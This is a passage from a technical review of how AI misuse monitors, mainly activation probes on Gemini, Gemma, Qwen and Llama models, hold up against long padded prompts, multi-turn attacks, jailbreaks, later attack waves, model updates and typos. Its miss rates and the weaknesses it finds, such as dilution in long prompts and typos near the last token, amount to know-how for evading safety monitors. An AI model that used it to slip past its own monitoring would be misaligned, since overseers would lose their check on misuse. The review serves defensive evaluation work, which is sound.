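$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the token's score and $\alpha_j$ its attention weight. The highest $\bar v_t$ is the output. Only the relative weights within a window matter, so code elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute the harmful passage. A stray high-scoring token raises an alarm only if it outweighs its neighbours. This probe missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts without training on any long prompts. Training on long prompts would have cost 22 times as much, mainly because their activations don't fit in the processors' memory.

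The long-prompt test is small. The published miss rates are consistent with a set of 231 attacks, so 3.0% means seven misses, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.5% to 6.1%. The long-trained probe's 1.3% doesn't match a whole number of misses out of 231, so it may come from different prompts or from an average over several runs. Neither explanation could account for the difference between 1.3% and 87.9%.

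The plain attention probe's failure on long prompts does not show up in tests on short ones. Applying the validation formula to the test results on ordinary short prompts and short attacks gives 1.2% for the plain attention probe and 1.4% for the selected probe, so a developer who tested only on these would have preferred the plain attention probe.

The tests also leave a large gap between short attacks (fewer than 10,000 tokens) and padded ones (around 900,000). In the attention example above, the harmful passage's share of the weight falls to half at about 7,500 tokens. The plain attention probe might therefore start to fail at ordinary lengths, such as that of a long coding session, but the published results don't show at what length this happens.

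### No probe was best on every shift

The table shows error rates in percent under the final weights. The last row is for a language model instructed to classify the prompt.

| Classifier | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Red-team rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
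| Linear probe, mean | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 |
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1 | 1.7 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 11.3 | 27.6 |
| MultiMax | 0.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 5.2 | 44.8 |
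| Attention training, maximum in use | 1.9 | 44.0 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

The probe that used attention in training and a maximum at inference missed the fewest multi-turn attacks, jailbreaks and red-team rewrites. But it flagged 44% of long harmless prompts, so it would be useless for a product with many of them. The researchers report results at one threshold per probe and no AUROC on the Gemini data, so it isn't clear how much of this probe's advantage comes from ranking attacks above harmless prompts more reliably and how much from flagging more prompts.

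Whether the training data included a distribution shift did not predict how difficult that shift would be. The selected probe was trained without long prompts and missed only 3.0% of long attacks, but it missed 26% of multi-turn attacks despite having trained on some. This may be because its training data contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, compared with 1,928 short ones. Multi-turn attacks may also be harder to detect because the harmful intent emerges gradually. Training a probe on many more of them would help separate the two explanations.

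The selected probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, compared with 8.6% of the plain attacks they disguise. The added jailbreak text may itself raise the probe's score. Applying the same alterations to harmless requests would test this, but the test sets include no such matched negatives. The mean-pooled linear probe did worse on the jailbreaks, missing 70% of them compared with 14% of the plain attacks.

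The selected probe also flagged 6.7% of the harmless short security questions and 11.5% of the harmless multi-turn security conversations. Flash did worse, flagging 14.1% and 19.7%. The short questions include one about how attackers exploited a known software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach. The low weight on these false positives makes sense if security questions are rare in the product's traffic, but a company selling a tool to security teams would need to give them much more weight.

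### A hundred starting points for each probe

Probe training starts from random weights set by a seed, and different seeds can produce quite different probes. The researchers trained each architecture with 100 seeds, kept the probe with the lowest weighted error on the validation data, and reported its test results. They also reported the result for the seed that did best on the test data, an oracle selection that shows how much performance was lost by choosing the seed on validation data.

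| Architecture | Median seed | Chosen on validation data | Best on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Attention probe | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 8.4 | 8.6 | 4.7 |

These are overall test errors in percent. Choosing the seed by validation reduced the error by 0.8 percentage points on average across architectures, but the median reduction was only 0.3 points. For the linear probe with a moving average, the chosen seed was slightly worse than the median seed.

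The attention probe's best seed had a lower test error than any seed of the selected architecture. Some starting weights apparently produce an attention probe that handles the test shifts well, but the developers could not identify them from short validation prompts. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might help. Validating on even a few dozen long prompts might show which seeds fail on them, and would take far fewer resources than training on long prompts. However, long prompts would then no longer be an unseen shift.

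The reported uncertainty also depends on seeds, because the researchers resampled the 100 training runs to estimate how often one architecture would beat another. The selected architecture beat the plain attention probe in more than 99.6% of resamples but beat the AlphaEvolve probe in only 51%, so those two are effectively tied. The resampling keeps the nine test sets fixed. Like the standard error reported for PACS, it therefore doesn't measure how much the results could change on a new kind of traffic.

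### Architectures chosen with the test results in view

The researchers chose between architectures less strictly than between seeds. They compared all the probes on the test data before selecting one, which counts as oracle selection under DomainBed's rules. This probably did little to inflate the overall score, because the leading architectures were nearly tied and the selected probe didn't have the lowest error. A variant that took the maximum over single tokens had an error of 2.50%, against 2.64% for the selected probe, but the researchers passed it over because its results varied more between seeds.

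The long-prompt result is more vulnerable to this problem. The researchers designed the new architectures because existing probes failed on long prompts, and they report no separate set of long prompts for development. Their 3.0% miss rate is good evidence of how the probe would handle new prompts padded in the same way, but not of how it would handle an unanticipated shift. The attention probe's 87.9% is a better guide to that, since its architecture came from earlier work and nobody had adapted it to long prompts.

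The published error rates allow a rough version of leave-one-domain-out selection. Suppose a developer had no long prompts and chose the architecture with the lowest weighted error on the other seven test sets. Among the probes trained on short prompts, that would be a version of the selected architecture that has 20 sets of attention weights instead of 10 and takes a maximum over single tokens when in use. On long prompts, this probe missed no attacks but flagged 6.5% of harmless prompts. Out of 100,000 long harmless prompts, it would send about 6,500 to a second check, compared with 1,200 for the selected probe. Using the long-prompt results to choose the architecture therefore greatly reduced false alarms on long prompts.

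The AlphaEvolve probe has a more direct link to the test conditions. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe architectures, starting from an attention probe. None of the candidates were trained on long prompts, but the data used to score them included some. The resulting probe's development therefore involved long prompts, even though the researchers later retrained it on the standard short data.

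Kramár and colleagues argue that this didn't contaminate the results much, because the same architecture also did well on another model, Gemma 2 9B, and on unrelated tasks such as classifying news. That shows the architecture is useful elsewhere, but the plain attention probe did equally well on those tasks (both had a median AUROC of 0.983). We therefore can't tell from them whether the search gave the AlphaEvolve probe an advantage on long prompts.

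The search also exploited noise. The researchers attribute much of its early improvement to lucky seeds, and the final architecture gained less on the test data than it had during the search. They reduced the problem by running several seeds for each candidate. A developer who lets an automated system try thousands of probes needs a final test set that the system never uses, because with so many attempts, a small random advantage is likely to determine which probe wins.

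A similar uncertainty affects the results for combining the probe with Flash. The combined system uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low and sends the remaining prompts to Flash. Its overall error was lower than that of either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide. The paper first says that the researchers set the two cutoffs on validation data, but later says that the results came from trying thresholds and plotting the test error. If they picked the best point on the test curve, the reported gain is somewhat too high.

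### Synthetic attacks and missing live results

Only the harmless examples in these tests include real user traffic. Experts chose the short attacks, and most of the other attacks are modified versions of short requests. The multi-turn conversations, both harmful and harmless, are synthetic. Kramár and colleagues don't describe any of the attack sets as coming from live use, so the miss rates depend on how well experts and Gemini imitated real attackers.

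The modified attacks also overlap in content. The researchers made the 17,108 prompts in the jailbreak test set by applying a list of alterations to at most 918 short test attacks. A probe that misses one of these attacks may miss many of its variants too, so the number of prompts makes the jailbreak result look more precise than it is. The red-team rewrites reuse the same short attacks, so a mistake in labelling one of them can affect three of the nine error rates.

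The researchers say their findings informed Google's successful deployment of probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. They don't report the false-positive rate, detection rate or share of requests flagged in live use, and they don't say which architecture Google deployed. Anthropic published the share of production traffic that its probe flagged, which a company can measure without labels.

According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro reached the company's alert threshold for help with serious cyberattacks, but not the critical level itself. Google said it would continue to deploy mitigations, which it assessed to "substantially reduce the risk posed". This assessment covers the mitigations as a whole, so it cannot be used to check the error rates measured for the probes.

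## Detectors tested on later attacks and later model versions

Each of Google's test sets imitates a change that the researchers expected. A developer with dated examples can avoid guessing what will change by using a temporal split, which means training on examples up to a certain date and testing on later ones. For a white-box monitor, this covers only part of what changes over time, because the developer also modifies or replaces the model whose activations the monitor uses.

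### Three rules from malware detection

New malware is often a variant of older malware. If a researcher randomly splits a collection into training and test sets, the training set will probably contain a close variant of most malicious programs in the test set. A deployed classifier also receives malware from families that appeared after it was trained.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three rules for a realistic test:

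- Every training example must be older than every test example.
- The malicious and harmless examples in each test period must date from that same period.
- The share of malicious examples in the test must match the share in the wild, which they put at about 10% for Android apps.

They applied the rules to two published classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. The table gives F1 scores when the training and test sets contain the same share of malware.

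| Split | DREBIN, 10% malware | MaMaDroid, 10% malware | DREBIN, 90% malware | MaMaDroid, 90% malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| All three rules, except the share in the 90% columns | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

When 10% of the apps were malware, the temporal split cut DREBIN's F1 score from 0.91 to 0.58. At 90% malware the loss almost disappeared, but only because F1 is nearly useless at that proportion, where a classifier that flagged every app would score 0.95.

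Drawing malware and harmless apps from different periods raised DREBIN's score from 0.58 to 0.77. A classifier can then score well by telling old apps from new ones, for example by the Android functions they call, without recognizing malware. Training data for monitors can have the same fault. If the jailbreaks come from 2023 forums and the harmless prompts from 2026 conversations, a probe can learn to separate the two by the names of newer products.

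To compare classifiers over time, Pendlebury and colleagues calculate a score $f_k$ for each of $N$ months and take the area under the resulting curve:

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f_k+f_{k+1}}{2}.$$

Over 24 months, a deep-learning classifier scored 0.64 and DREBIN 0.58, although they had looked about equal on the random split. DREBIN was ahead for the first few months, so it might be better for a developer who retrains often. However, the extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that classifiers may not remain consistent over time even with retraining.

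*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) split yearbook photos, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and titles of research papers by time. Scores were 4.0 points lower on later years for satellite images and 18.5 points lower for yearbook photos. The drop averaged 11.5 points over six tasks, although the abstract gives 20%. Like WILDS, *Wild-Time* included only datasets with substantial drops, so neither figure estimates a typical loss. None of 12 alternative methods was consistently more robust than plain training.

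Performance did not always decline steadily. Models trained on yearbook photos from before 1970 did better on photos from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986. A developer therefore can't safely predict the drop in performance after a year from the drop after six months. Yao and colleagues also ran a streaming test, which updates the model at each time step and tests it on the next few. This more closely matches the use of a monitor that its developer retrains regularly.

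### Ten months of jailbreaks

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) ran a temporal test on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated February to December 2023. Their main detector is a text classifier fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B. They trained it on the first month of data, with human labels, and then either left it fixed or retrained it every week. For the retraining, the previous week's detector labelled the new prompts, so only the first month needed human labels.

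The paper gives several miss rates, which differ in the period and the false-positive rate.

| Detector | Test period | False-positive rate | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Start | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Fixed | Last month | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| Fixed | All months after training | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| Fixed | All months after training | 1% | 2.0% |
| Retrained on its own labels | Last month | 0.1% | 0.3% |
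| Retrained on its own labels | All months after training | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Retrained on its own labels | All months after training | 1% | 0.2% |

The fixed detector clearly got worse, but the figures don't show whether it was still getting worse at the end. The 4.2% is an average over ten training runs, with a confidence interval of two points either way, while the 5.5% comes from a single run. Each month also has only about 2,000 harmless prompts, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% means two false alarms.

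When the detector started with a month of human-labelled data, retraining it weekly on its own labels worked as well as retraining it on human labels. But with only one week of human-labelled data to start, weekly retraining on its own labels did slightly worse than no retraining, missing 2.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 2.0% for the detector that wasn't retrained. Retraining monthly instead of weekly raised the miss rate to 3.3%. Early labelling errors can persist because the detector keeps learning from them.

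One variant in the study is close to a white-box monitor, because it leaves Llama's weights unchanged and trains only a classification head on the model's activations. At a 1% false-positive rate, this head missed 3.6% of jailbreaks when left fixed, 0.1% when retrained on human labels and 4.4% when retrained on its own labels. The activations therefore still contained the information needed to detect later jailbreaks, but the head's own labels were too poor to train it to use that information. This is a single run, but it is a reason not to assume that self-labelling will keep a probe up to date.

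Self-labelling also benefits from how common jailbreaks are in this dataset, where they make up 17% of prompts. The researchers found only 54 among about 19,700 prompts from WildChat, or 0.3%, though they probably missed some because they examined only prompts that had drawn a toxic reply. If a detector caught nearly all jailbreaks and flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, about one in 200 of the prompts it labelled as jailbreaks in this dataset would be harmless. At WildChat's rate, it would be about one in four, and the detector would then train on those errors.

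A temporal split can only include changes that happened during the period it covers. Piet and colleagues restricted their dataset to jailbreaks written by people, which evolved gradually in 2023. When they tested the retrained detector on two kinds of automatically generated attack, it caught 12% of GCG attacks and 9% of AutoDAN attacks. A separate method, which checks whether a suspicious prompt also gets the model to answer other harmful questions, caught 59% and 40%, respectively.

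### Shortcuts that work in every month

Most of the jailbreaks have simulated dates. About 3,000 of them come from 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where users shared jailbreaks and voted on them. For each day, the researchers drew ten templates at random. Half the time, on average, the draw favored templates with more total votes, to imitate novices who use whatever is popular. Otherwise it favored templates whose votes were rising fastest, to imitate experienced users who follow trends. How fast the attacks appear to change therefore depends on how well this sampling imitates real attackers.

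The other 900 jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, a collection from online forums and prompt-sharing sites, while all the harmless prompts come from WildChat. A detector could separate most of the examples by source, much like the malicious-prompt probes trained on single-class datasets. Neither the temporal split nor TESSERACT's rule about matching periods would reveal this, because the sources are the same in every month and the rule concerns only dates.

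Piet and colleagues also removed JailbreakHub's harmless prompts, which were mostly about role-play and world-building, because they don't represent ordinary use. Removing them is reasonable for estimating false alarms on ordinary traffic, but they are the harmless prompts most like jailbreaks, and testing on them could have shown whether the detector flags any long role-play. To test for a source shortcut, a developer could keep them and score the 54 jailbreaks from WildChat separately. A developer could also hold out a source and a period together, for instance by training on early JailbreakChat prompts and testing on later ones from JailbreakHub.

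Later attacks can also reuse old templates, since popular ones can recur for months with a different harmful question inserted each time. Suppose 80% of the last month's jailbreaks used templates from the first month, and the detector caught all of those. The overall miss rate of 5.5% would then mean that it missed 27.5% of the jailbreaks with newer templates. Developers should report results separately for templates that first appeared after the training period.

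### When the monitored model changes

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how well linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B keep working after routine updates to those models. The probes detect harmful prompts, high-stakes prompts and personal data, and distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound unsafe. Duan trained the probes on the original models, froze them, and ran the same test prompts through modified versions of the models.

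Some of the modifications were forms of quantization, which stores or computes a model's numbers with fewer bits to save resources. Others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model. Each case in the table is one combination of model, property, update, layer and probe training sample.

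| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, by kind | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging the LoRA matrices into the model's weights gave almost the same results as keeping them separate, so the damage came from the fine-tuning, not from how the model was served. The share of cases with a drop of at least 0.05 ranged from 8% for the unsafe-sounding prompts to 57% for personal data. AUROC also understated the practical loss. Across all updates, the high-stakes probes' median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but their median detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell by nearly 12 percentage points.

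Probes retrained on the new activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so most of the information was still there after an update. Duan also tried repairing the frozen probes without labels, by running the same prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map $A$ from the new activations to the old ones. The frozen probe then scores $Ax'$ instead of the new activation $x'$. Of the 216 cases tested, 111 needed repair, and this method met Duan's criterion of recovering at least half of the lost AUROC in all 111. That criterion is lenient, but the probes for harmful prompts and personal data returned to about their original AUROC. To use this method, a developer has to save the old model, or at least its activations on a set of prompts.

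Predicting which probes will need repair is harder. Duan trained a predictor on features available before the update, such as the layer and the probe's original AUROC. For an unseen type of update, its ranking of the losses correlated at 0.72 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For an unseen model, the figures were 0.67 and 0.64, so the predictor added little.

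Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, repeated the test for unsafe-sounding prompts, the property on which Duan's probes were most stable, and found larger losses. After they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests, the probes' AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.08, and on Qwen2.5-3B it fell by 0.08 to 0.10. In Duan's repair test, the median loss for this property was at most 0.01. The two studies used different fine-tuning data, which may explain the difference. Both found that fine-tuning did more damage than quantization. Developers should retest a probe after their own updates, even if it still worked after someone else's.

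### Moving a probe to a different model

A completely new model may have activation vectors of a different length, so the old probe can't be applied at all. Bakker and Louizos avoid this by describing each text by its similarity to a fixed set of anchor texts. If $g(x)$ joins the activations from all layers into one vector, the coordinate for anchor $a_i$ is the angle

$$r_i(x)=\arccos\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert}.$$

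With 600 anchors, every model yields 600 angles per input, whatever its size. A developer trains the probe on the old model's angles, runs the anchors through the new model and applies the probe unchanged. This requires no labelled examples for the new model.

In the safety test, each model wrote its own replies to prompts from two datasets, and the probe had to predict which replies Llama Guard would label unsafe. The researchers held out each of six models in turn and picked a probe from the other five using only those models' labels, which avoids oracle selection. They then tested three models from other families.

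| Model the probe is tested on | AUROC, BeaverTails | AUROC, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| The model it was trained on | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| Held-out model from the group of six | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 | 0.726 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.669 |

The BeaverTails results for the three new families are very uncertain because only 1.0% to 4.8% of their replies were unsafe, or about two to ten replies in a test set of 200 prompts. But the pattern is similar on ToxicChat for Gemma and GPT-OSS, so success within the group of six did not guarantee success on another family.

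A probe can fail to transfer even when the new model contains the information it needs. A probe that predicts whether a solution to a maths problem will be correct scored near chance (0.52) when moved to GPT-OSS, but one trained on GPT-OSS reached 0.79.

Changing the data along with the model made the results worse. When only the model was new, the probe's AUROC on ToxicChat was 0.836, but it was 0.651 when the probe had been trained on BeaverTails instead of ToxicChat. The AUROC on BeaverTails similarly fell from 0.864 to 0.796 when the probe had been trained on ToxicChat. A test that changes only the model will therefore overestimate the probe's performance if the traffic is changing too.

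The angles also help with smaller updates. After the refusal fine-tuning, probes that used the angles lost at most 0.012 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.033 to 0.042 on Qwen2.5-3B.

### Numerical differences between serving set-ups

A model can produce slightly different activations for the same text even when its weights haven't changed. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can affect the order in which a chip adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested them with other batch sizes and number formats.

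When the probe used the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of its classifications changed between set-ups, and accuracy changed by at most 0.47 points. At the twentieth generated token, 2.8% changed, nearly all in cases where the generated text also differed between set-ups. A small rounding difference can change which token the model ranks first, which may change all the text after it. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size led to different tokens in the two runs in 25% of cases by the twentieth token.

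| Classifications that changed at the twentieth generated token | Share |
|---|---|
| Same text at every position checked | 0.15% |
| Different text | 12.9% |

The classifications changed equally often in both directions, so overall accuracy changed much less than individual classifications did. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 classifications.

The probes detected spam and the sentiment of film reviews, not misuse. A safety monitor with a strict threshold may be affected more, because more of the attacks it should catch could lie close to the threshold. The effect at the prompt is still far smaller than the losses from fine-tuning, so developers can usually ignore it there. However, they do need to handle invalid numbers, which Gemma-3-4B produced at three of the four layers tested when run in float16, another 16-bit format.

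### Replaying old conversations through a new model

Before releasing a new model version, a developer can replay labelled conversations through it to see whether the old probe still works. To isolate the effect of the model's new weights, the developer should keep the prompts, system prompt, formatting, token positions, number format and batch size the same, along with the probe's layer, weights, pooling rule and threshold.

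For monitors that use the model's replies, the developer also needs to feed the old replies to the new model rather than have it generate new ones. Otherwise, the test mixes a change in activations with a change in text. The developer still needs a second test on replies from the new model, because the monitor will process those in deployment. These replies need new labels, since the new model may refuse a request that the old one answered. For deception probes, even an identical reply may need a new label, because the new model may represent as true a statement that the old one represented as false.

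The developer can replay the conversations through the old model on two serving set-ups to measure how many classifications change from numerical noise alone. The developer should also count false alarms at the old threshold, because AUROC doesn't change when all scores shift by the same amount.

A replay can also show why a monitor got worse. Suppose its detection rate on labelled samples falls from 80% to 60% in the month after an upgrade. If replaying the old conversations through the new model gives 62%, the upgrade caused most of the loss, and realigning or retraining the probe on existing data may be enough. If the replay gives 79%, the attacks have changed, and the developer needs to collect new ones.

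## Tests built from deliberately chosen hard inputs

A developer who has no later attacks to test on can choose inputs that should be hard for the monitor, for instance by altering known attacks until the monitor's score drops. A network security study directly tested whether passing such a test means that a monitor will also catch attacks nobody has seen yet, and this inference failed by a wide margin.

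### Altered attacks and unseen attack families

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested network intrusion detectors, which involve no activation probes or language models. Each detector classifies network flows (records of an exchange between two computers) using 82 numbers, such as duration and packet size. The study is still useful for probe developers because it measures both robustness to altered attacks and detection of new ones, using the same detectors and data at the same 1% false-positive rate. Zaro originally planned to use altered attacks as a substitute for new ones, and included held-out attack families only to check that the substitute worked.

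The main dataset, a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, covers five days of traffic and six usable attack families, including port scans, password guessing, and flooding from one machine (DoS) or many (DDoS). Zaro trained two detectors based on decision trees and two based on neural networks, each five times with different random samples.

To measure robustness, Zaro searched for changes to known attacks that would lower a detector's score. The search could change only the 42 features that an attacker can influence, and could at most roughly double a typical feature's value. To measure detection of new attacks, Zaro retrained each detector without one of the six attack families and tested it on that family, repeating this for every family. The table gives detection rates in percent.

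| Detector | Known attacks, unaltered | Known attacks, altered | Blends of two known families | Families left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0 | 99.7 | 94.8 | 76.2 |
| XGBoost | 100.0 | 99.7 | 93.4 | 40.2 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9 | 90.9 | 90.8 | 25.8 |
| Transformer | 99.9 | 94.6 | 70.6 | 22.8 |

A developer who used the altered attacks to estimate detection of new families would have overestimated it by 24 to 72 percentage points. The altered attacks were little better for choosing a detector. The tree-based detectors correctly ranked above the neural networks, but the random forest and XGBoost tied at 99.7% even though the random forest caught almost twice as many unseen attacks. The rank correlation was 0.60, which could easily be chance with only four detectors (p = 0.21).

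The averages in the last column combine very different results. All four detectors caught essentially every DDoS attack without having trained on any, presumably because DoS attacks were still in the training data. But the neural networks caught only 4% of DoS attacks when they had trained on DDoS attacks and not on DoS. Some results also varied widely between training runs. The random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans in two runs and about 25% in the other three, so a developer who trained it once could have reported either figure.

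Much of the problem didn't show up in AUROC. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 on unseen port scans but caught only 10% of them at the 1% threshold, because the scans scored above most harmless flows but below the most unusual ones.

Zaro also repeated the comparison with a temporal split, training on the earliest 70% of each family's flows and testing on the latest 30%. The gap between altered and unseen attacks was 29 points for the random forest (24 on the random split), 61 for XGBoost (60) and 62 for the convolutional network (65). Zaro did not rerun the transformer. Five days of traffic can't show how detectors' performance changes over months, but the result rules out the random split as the cause of the gap. On a second dataset, the gaps for the same three detectors were 17, 28 and 68 points.

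### Why an altered attack is easier than a new one

An altered attack stays close to the original, and a new family may not. For a linear detector with score $w\cdot x+b$, this can be made exact. If a search may change each feature in a set $C$ by at most $\epsilon$, it can lower the score by at most

$$\epsilon\sum_{i\in C}|w_i|.$$

Suppose the absolute values of these weights add up to 10 and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Then no permitted change can lower the score by more than 2, so the detector still catches every known attack that clears the threshold by 3. This guarantee does not cover a new family, which can differ from the known attacks by far more than 0.2 and in features outside $C$.

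Zaro's detectors are not linear, but an exact calculation for the two tree-based ones led to a similar conclusion. For at least 99.8% of a sample of known attacks, it proved that no permitted change would get the attack past the detector. A weak search therefore can't explain XGBoost's 40% detection rate on new families. Zaro suggests, but did not verify, that the trees rely heavily on features the search could not change, such as the server's replies. A new family can differ in those features too.

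Allowing larger changes does not solve the problem. When Zaro let a typical feature change about fivefold, detection fell to 19% for the convolutional network and 67% for the transformer but stayed at 99% for the tree-based detectors. These estimates were too low for the convolutional network and far too high for the other three detectors.

Some new attack families closely resemble old ones. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for users who try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, often over a series of questions. The detector uses the text of the questions and their similarity to one another, not activations. When one attack family at a time was left out of training, the detector caught an average of 99.98% of the attacks in the missing family, with no false alarms. Presumably the families share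 the pattern of related questions that the detector relies on, so leaving one out removes little information. Near-perfect detection of held-out families can therefore mean either that the detector has learned something general or that the families are nearly the same. Developers should report how closely each held-out family resembles the training data.

### Synthetic changes to photographs

Computer-vision researchers had found a similar mismatch years earlier. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers on synthetic changes, such as added noise or simulated fog, and on new, unmodified photographs. More accurate classifiers tend to do better on everything, so the researchers measured robustness as

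$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}(f)),$$

where $\beta$ is the accuracy on new photographs that ordinary classifiers with the same familiar accuracy would be expected to have. If a classifier gets 75% of the new photographs right and $\beta$ is 73%, then $\rho$ is 2 points.

Robustness to synthetic changes was a poor predictor of $\rho$ on ImageNetV2, a set of photographs collected by repeating the original test set's procedure. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for tiny pixel changes chosen to cause errors. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and it did not help every model.

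A later study, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025), is more favourable to synthetic tests. Across models that label each part of a street scene, average performance on synthetic corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with performance in real bad weather and at night. Unlike Taori and colleagues, the researchers did not subtract the performance expected from each model's general quality, so some of the correlation may only show that better models do better on both kinds of test.

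How well a synthetic corruption predicted real performance also depended on the type of corruption. Synthetic snow predicted performance in real snow well (0.867), but changes in brightness predicted performance at night poorly (0.270). Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better (0.680) than synthetic fog did (0.349), so the test that most closely imitates the expected change is not necessarily the most predictive.

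A developer can build a test by collecting unaltered inputs that an existing classifier gets wrong. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 network misclassified them. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than this one scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above its accuracy, each extra percentage point of ordinary accuracy came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. So the photographs were hard mainly for networks no more accurate than the one used to choose them.

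A test built from a monitor's past mistakes can make a replacement look better than the original even when the two are equally good. Suppose the old and new probes each miss 10 of the same 100 attacks, with four misses in common. On the old probe's 10 misses, the old probe scores 0% and the new one 60%. On the 16 attacks that at least one of them missed, each scores 37.5%.

### Ordinary typos

David and colleagues measured how everyday typing mistakes affect activation probes. Their edits imitated a hurried user's mistakes, such as hitting a neighbouring key, typing a full stop instead of a question mark or capitalizing a letter too early, and averaged 3.3 characters per message. Another language model compared the replies to clean and edited prompts, including some with much heavier typos, and judged that the meaning had survived in 94.6% of cases.

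At a 1% false-positive rate, the linear probe on the last token of the user's message caught 97.4% of malicious prompts without the typos and 85.4% with them. Its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. The detection rates of the three probes that pool the whole message fell by at most 0.5 percentage points.

The difference comes from where the probe takes its activations. A typo rotates the activation vector at the affected token by 43° to 56° on average, but within about ten tokens the effect falls below 15% of its original size. Several of the edits were at or near the end of the message, next to the only token the linear probe uses. A larger classifier on the same token lost just as much (12.5 points), so the loss came from the token's position rather than the probe's simplicity.

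David and colleagues do not claim this mixture of edits is typical, so the 12-point loss does not predict the loss on real traffic. They cite an estimate that over 40% of real inputs contain typos or grammatical errors. If 40% of attacks contained mistakes as damaging as these, the average loss would be 4.8 points. A developer could get a better estimate by matching the rate and position of mistakes in the test to those in the product's own traffic.

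A probe that detects most attacks containing typos can still miss most attacks from an unfamiliar source. When the researchers added a short fixed text after each message and trained the probe on the end of that text, detection with typos rose from 85.4% to 98.7%, but detection on the left-out datasets rose only from 38.9% to 47.2%. As with the intrusion detectors, a developer needs to measure both detection with typos and detection on unfamiliar sources.

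### The worst subgroup in existing data

Hard cases can also come from the data a developer already has. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, define a model's worst-case performance over all subgroups that make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data. The developer chooses attributes $Z$, such as a prompt's length and language, but does not have to define the subgroups in advance. If $\mu(Z)$ is the expected error for cases with attributes $Z$, the worst-case error is

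$$W_\alpha=\mathbb{E}\left[\mu(Z)\mid \mu(Z)\ge q_{1-\alpha}\right],$$

where $q_{1-\alpha}$ is the level that $\mu(Z)$ exceeds in a share $\alpha$ of cases. In other words, $W_\alpha$ is the average error on the worst share $\alpha$.

Suppose a monitor has these results on a test set of attacks:

| Type of attack | Share of attacks | Missed |
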